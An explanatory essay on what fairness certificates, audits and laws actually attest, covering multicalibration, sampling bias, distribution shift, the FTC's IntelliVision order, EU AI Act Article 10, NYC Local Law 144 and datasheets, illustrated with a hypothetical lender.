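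Multicalibration's guarantee covers only groups that are in the specified collection and large enough to measure. It also takes the labels as given and doesn't equalize error rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend allowing unequal error rates with the example of Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews. Accurate predictions may produce more false positives in that group, and lowering its members' scores to prevent this would mislead them about their own risk.

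Calibrating scores within many groups takes more data than calibrating them only overall. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that learning scores with an average calibration error of ε takes about 1/ε³ people when the number of groups grows as ε shrinks, compared with about 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes about 1,000 times as many people, rather than 100 times.

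Checking existing scores can be harder than producing good ones. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) proves that for some collections of groups, a developer can efficiently learn multicalibrated scores, but no efficient method can closely estimate the multicalibration error of existing scores (assuming, as most computer scientists do, that certain problems have no fast solution). A certifier who can search the collection efficiently can instead check a stricter condition called swap multicalibration. Scores that pass this check are also multicalibrated, but scores that fail it might still be multicalibrated.

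### Who is in the sample

All of these calculations assume that the certifier knows which group each person belongs to. If the lender never recorded this, the certifier might guess from names or addresses, and Huang and Hooker warn that such guesses bias the measured gap. Suppose the guesses are right for 80% of each group, and the mistakes are unrelated to who got a loan. The 30-point gap in approval rates would then be measured as 18 points. If the certifier instead mistook ten of the 20 approved people in B for members of A, and nobody else, the measured gap would be 43 points. A larger sample would make these measurements more precise, but it would not correct the bias caused by the wrong guesses.

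Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) argue in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* that image collections of any size can't support reliable claims about how a model will perform in the world, because nobody can list all possible images and draw from them at random. A lender can sample its past applicants at random because it can list them. But a random sample from one branch represents only that branch, and Singh and colleagues advise auditors to limit their conclusions to the population they sampled.

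The company under audit may also choose the sample. If the lender left six of A's ten approved defaulters out of the file, A's false positive rate would fall from 20% to 9%, and an auditor could not detect the omission from the remaining rows. Segal and colleagues point out that a company that knows the test cases in advance could train an unfair model to behave well on them. A certifier can reduce both risks by drawing the sample independently and keeping it secret.

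### When the population changes

A group's error rates depend on its mix of people as well as on the model. If both groups had A's mix when the certifier tested the model, and one had B's mix the following year, a 14-point gap in false positive rates would appear.

Kang, Li and colleagues, in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, offer a certificate that allows for limited change. It states the worst average loss, such as the share of wrong predictions, that a model could have on any population that has equal base rates and is within a stated distance of the tested one. They use the Hellinger distance,

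H = √(1 − Σ√(p<sub>i</sub>q<sub>i</sub>))

where p<sub>i</sub> and q<sub>i</sub> are the shares of each kind of person in the two populations. It is 0 if the populations are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

The lender's file contains four kinds of person, one for each combination of group and repayment, who make up 25%, 25%, 16% and 34% of it. The nearest population with equal base rates is at a distance of about 0.065, with a base rate of 41% in both groups. If the certificate allowed a distance of only 0.05, it would cover no population with equal base rates, and the certifier could not issue it. If it allowed a distance of 0.1, the model would be wrong about at most 24% of people in any such population, compared with 20% in the file, provided its error rate for each kind of person stayed the same. This calculation treats the file as the whole tested population, and allowing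 for sampling error would weaken the guarantee further.

The certificate doesn't cover populations where the groups' base rates still differ, and the lender's next applicants will probably be such a population. It also limits only the average loss, which can stay low while mistakes fall mainly on one group. Kang and colleagues show that if the loss for each group and outcome separately is also below some limit, the gaps in approval and error rates are below that limit too. But the lender refuses half of the good payers in group B, so the lowest limit it could offer is 50 percentage points. Nobody can know at the time of the test whether next year's applicants will stay within the stated distance of the tested population, so the lender would have to keep comparing the two.

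## What laws, standards and certificates attest

A truthful certificate must specify a property, a population, a use, a tolerance and its evidence. Laws, standards and certification schemes usually specify some of these and leave the rest to the company that builds the system. None of those described below requires a dataset to be free of bias. A US regulator has taken action against a company that advertised its software as free of bias.

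### The IntelliVision case

In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive advertising, announced a case against IntelliVision Technologies. The company sold facial recognition software for home security systems that let residents in by scanning their faces. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the company promised "Zero gender or racial bias through model training with millions of faces" on its website, and also advertised models "developed with multi-ethnic and gender datasets to ensure no built-in bias".

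Both slogans present the training data as proof that the model is unbiased. The FTC alleged that the company had no tests showing this. IntelliVision had submitted its algorithms to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US measurement laboratory, in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and the published results showed error rates that differed by sex and region of birth. According to the FTC, the claim about the data was also wrong, because the company had used images of about 100,000 people and then generated variants of those images. Even millions of real faces would not have shown that the model was unbiased, because its error rates can only be measured by testing the model itself.

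One of the five commissioners supported the charge but declined to define bias. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argues that equal error rates are not necessarily the only or best definition. Others might consider what the developers intended, how careful they were, or whether a disparity reflects a real difference between groups. But IntelliVision used the word without defining it, so in Ferguson's view the company had to be able to support every reasonable interpretation. One of these is that false positive and false negative rates are equal across race and sex. (For a face scanner, a false positive lets a stranger in, and a false negative keeps a resident out.)

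By this reasoning, the lender would find it almost impossible to support an unqualified claim of "zero bias". Reasonable customers could take the phrase to mean equal approval rates, equal error rates or equally reliable approvals, and these can't all hold when base rates differ. In a test of face matching, the base rate is the share of scans that come from the registered person. The tester can avoid the conflict more easily there by making that share the same for every group, but no finite test could establish that bias is zero.

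IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC voted 5 to 0 to approve the final order and announced it on 14 January 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025) reported. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, the company may not misrepresent how its software performs for people of different genders, ethnicities and skin tones. It also may not claim "lack of bias" unless it already has competent and reliable testing to support the claim. Qualified people must run and evaluate the tests objectively, using methods that experts generally accept.

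The company must also keep records of the tests, including the method, the results, the number of images, the number of different people in them, any demographic information it collected, and anything that contradicts the results. The order lasts 20 years, and when the FTC announced the case, each violation of such an order could cost up to $51,744.

The order doesn't set an error rate or an acceptable gap. IntelliVision could presumably comply by advertising that its false positive rates for men and women differ by less than one percentage point, if a large enough test showed this. Probably no test would justify advertising "zero bias" again. The order binds only IntelliVision and those acting with it, but the law against deceptive advertising also applies to other companies that sell AI systems in the US.

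### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education and credit. The Act's consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, current as at 27 July 2026, requires developers to examine the data they use to train and test these systems for possible biases, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The relevant biases are those likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits.

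This legal test has no statistical threshold, so neither the 18-point gap in the lender's base rates nor a gap of zero would by itself decide whether the data comply with Article 10. The article also requires developers to formulate their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. The lender would have to write down, for example, that it assumes the recorded repayments match the real ones, which would at least let a regulator ask how it knows they do.

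Article 10 requires datasets to suit the system's intended purpose and be "sufficiently representative" for it. They have to be complete and free of errors only "to the best extent possible". Their statistical properties must be appropriate for the people on whom the system will be used, and the data must reflect the setting in which it will operate. A dataset containing only borrowers the lender had approved might therefore be inadequate for a model that will score all applicants. But the article doesn't specify how representative the data must be.

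The Commission's summary, printed above the legal text, omits these qualifications and describes the data as "relevant, representative, and free of errors". A reader who relied on it might conclude that a single wrong label makes a dataset unlawful. The Commission states that its summaries are not legally binding.

The AI Act doesn't settle what fairness means either. Davis and Schwemer examine how the Act and three other EU laws use the term, and they start from the premise that its legal meaning remains unclear, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law* (2026).

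### Sensitive data and the 2026 amendment

A lender can't compare error rates between ethnic groups without knowing or guessing its applicants' ethnicity. EU data protection law generally prohibits companies from processing data on ethnicity, religion, health and some other sensitive matters. The original AI Act made an exception for developers of high-risk systems who needed sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that came into force in July 2026, moved this exception to a new Article 4a and widened it.

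Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the law, shows that the exception now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems and those that develop or use other AI systems and models. The amendment doesn't oblige these additional organisations to look for bias. National Law Review reported that in January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities had recommended limiting processing under the exception to what is strictly necessary, and the adopted text applies that condition to everyone.

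The organisation must also show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. It must restrict access to the sensitive data, prevent other parties from obtaining or seeing them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

These safeguards protect applicants' privacy but could make independent certification harder. Read literally, they would stop the lender from giving a certifier its ethnicity data. The certifier might have to design the test, let the lender run it and rely on the rates the lender reported. If the lender then deleted the data, nobody could repeat the calculation. Sex and age are not on the list of specially protected data, so a certifier could check those groups without relying on the exception.

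The amendments also postponed the duties in Article 10. These will apply to high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules from 2 August 2028. The adopted text, published by the Council of the EU, refers to delays in preparing technical standards. Until the new dates, a company that claims to comply with Article 10 is describing preparation for a future obligation.

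### The draft European standard

At the Commission's request, European standards bodies are writing a standard on managing bias that fills in details Article 10 leaves open. They circulated a working draft in March 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. The current draft, prEN 18283, has been open for public comment since October.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes the draft as covering bias in data and bias from choices about the algorithm. Its scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". So what counts as bias depends at least partly on what the companies that build and use a system specify.

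*Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes the draft's method. The provider (the company that develops the system) identifies the groups at risk, starting from the categories in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. It chooses and justifies a metric for each risk and sets the tolerances before testing. It then records the results and its reasons in a "bias profile" in the system's technical documentation. The draft states that the metrics can't all be optimised at once. As in equivalence testing, the burden is on the provider to show that a system is acceptable. The draft requires providers to test the data and the system's output, but only recommends testing the system's effects in the world.

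The draft is close to what a meaningful certificate needs, because it requires the provider to write down the property, groups, tolerance and evidence. But two lenders could both comply with it while using different metrics. One might equalise error rates, and the other might keep its scores calibrated and accept the gap in error rates.

Napolitano mainly objects that the people affected won't see which choice the provider made, because only the provider and the authorities can see the bias profile. Global Witness, a campaign group, found that Facebook showed French job advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time, and those for mechanics to women 6% of the time. France's equality regulator ruled in 2025 that this was discriminatory. Meta, Facebook's owner, argued that its algorithm is designed to show each advertisement to the people most interested in it. The two sides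 disagreed about the right comparison, and under the draft standard the provider would choose the comparison first, in a document that outsiders can't read.

Most providers of high-risk systems in areas such as employment and credit will also assess their own compliance, then sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark, the European product label. In the international vocabulary for conformity assessment, this is a supplier's declaration, not a certification. The mark on a lending system would mean that the developer declares the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on data, but a borrower couldn't learn from it which error rates are equal.

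### Hiring audits and discrimination law in the United States

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, is much more specific about measurement. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen job applicants must have had an independent auditor examine the tool within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group, the same ratio used in the 80% rule. Groups are defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, though the auditor may leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data.

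Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio. An employer whose tool had the same selection rates as the lender's classifier could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaching that law, although doing so might breach others. The ratio also measures only independence, so it can't show whether the tool rejects a larger share of the good candidates in one group than in another.

If a tool produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, regardless of the cutoff the employer uses. Suppose a hiring tool gave the same scores as the lender's more refined model, with 40 people in A and 10 in B at 0.8, 15 in each group at 0.6, and everyone else at 0.2. The median is 0.2, so 55% of A and 25% of B score above it, a ratio of 0.45. If the employer interviews only people who score 0.8, the ratio for its decisions is 0.25. The audit would be correct,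 but an applicant who took 0.45 to describe the employer's decisions would be misled.

Few employers have published audits. Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers for a 2024 paper, and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because the law covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city agency in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors who checked the same companies found at least 17 potential cases.

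A low ratio can matter more under general discrimination law. US employers can be liable for a practice that has a disparate impact, meaning that it disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended to discriminate. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed it from its rules for organisations that receive federal funds. Job applicants can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 and an executive order can't repeal a statute.

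The federal government also uses "unbiased" in a different sense when it buys AI. A July 2025 executive order required agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to put these principles into their contracts and obtain documentation from vendors. The principles concern the content of a model's answers and don't require equal error rates or approval rates between groups.

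The two senses can conflict. The order gives the manipulation of racial or sexual representation in a model's outputs as an example of the ideology it opposes. Adjusting a model to describe doctors as women half the time would bring its output closer to independence, but an agency might regard the adjustment as bias.

These official texts differ in what they specify:

| Text | Property | Population | Tolerance | Evidence |
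|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelliVision order | Whatever the company claims | Whoever the claim covers | Not stated | Testing by methods that experts accept, with records |
| Article 10 | Examination and mitigation of harmful or discriminatory bias | People on whom the system will be used | "Sufficiently", "to the best extent possible" | The developer's technical documentation |
| Draft European standard | Metrics that the provider chooses and justifies | Groups that the provider finds to be at risk | Set by the provider before testing | Tests of data and output, with a bias profile |
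| Local Law 144 | Ratio of selection or scoring rates | Applicants by sex, race and their combinations | None | Independent audit within the past year |
| Federal purchasing rules | Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality | No groups of people | No numerical limit | Documentation from the vendor |

### Certificates and ratings

Some organisations offer certificates that go beyond legal compliance. IEEE, an international association of engineers, runs the CertifAIEd programme, in which trained assessors check a system against criteria for algorithmic bias, transparency, accountability and privacy. The bias criteria concern how an organisation identifies and manages bias in a particular use. The certificate therefore attests mainly to the organisation's practices and doesn't guarantee a fixed limit on the gap between groups.

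India's approach is more numerical. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government body, published a voluntary standard for assessing and rating fairness in 2023. The assessor estimates the risk of bias, sets thresholds for the fairness metrics that suit the system, and then tests the system against those thresholds.

The case for such schemes is reasonable. A small lender that buys a credit model may not have the data or staff to test it. An assessor can ask the developer for evidence that the lender would never see. If the assessor sets the metrics and thresholds in advance, the developer can't pick whichever result looks best. A public body can also require a rating from every bidder for a contract, which gives developers a reason to run tests they might otherwise skip.

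The main criticism is that a label hides the choice of definition, and this choice can reverse the result. Suppose a certifier rates the lender by subtracting the average gap between A and B, in percentage points, from 100. The certifier could rate the lender's original decisions or the alternative described earlier, which uses lotteries to give the two groups equal error rates:

| Gaps included in the rating | Original decisions | Equal-error decisions |
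|---|---|---|
| False positive and false negative rates | 78 | 100 |
| Repayment rates of approved and refused people | 100 | 85 |
| All four | 89 | 93 |

A certifier who cared only about separation would prefer the equal-error decisions, and one who cared only about sufficiency would prefer the original decisions. The combined rating still depends on the certifier's decision to count a point of one gap as much as a point of another, though it looks more neutral. It also doesn't show why the lender lost points, so a borrower who sees 89 can't tell that the lender refuses half of the good payers in group B.

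Publishing the metric, groups and tolerance next to the rating would answer most of this criticism. A buyer who disagreed with the certifier's definition could disregard the rating and use the underlying figures. Publishing these details wouldn't correct wrong labels in the lender's records, though.

### Datasheets

A datasheet describes a dataset without rating it. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018 that every dataset come with one, like those that manufacturers supply with electronic components. The dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what each row represents, how they collected and labelled the data, and which uses to avoid. They also state whether the rows are a sample from a larger population and whether they know of any errors.

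A datasheet suits a publisher who doesn't know how others will use the data, because it can give useful facts without promising that every later model will be fair. If a lender had kept records only of the people it approved, the datasheet would state that the equal repayment rates of 80% don't describe all applicants. The hypothetical bank that trained its model on Adult would learn from a datasheet that the labels record income, not repayment.

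But a datasheet is only as reliable as the people who fill it in, and nobody has to check their answers. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that creators can't anticipate every use of a dataset and may lack the demographic information needed to find bias. If clerks had lost some of group B's payments without anyone noticing, the lender could honestly write that it knew of no errors. The lender would help a buyer more by disclosing that clerks entered the payments by hand and that nobody had compared the entries with bank statements, because the buyer would then know what to check.
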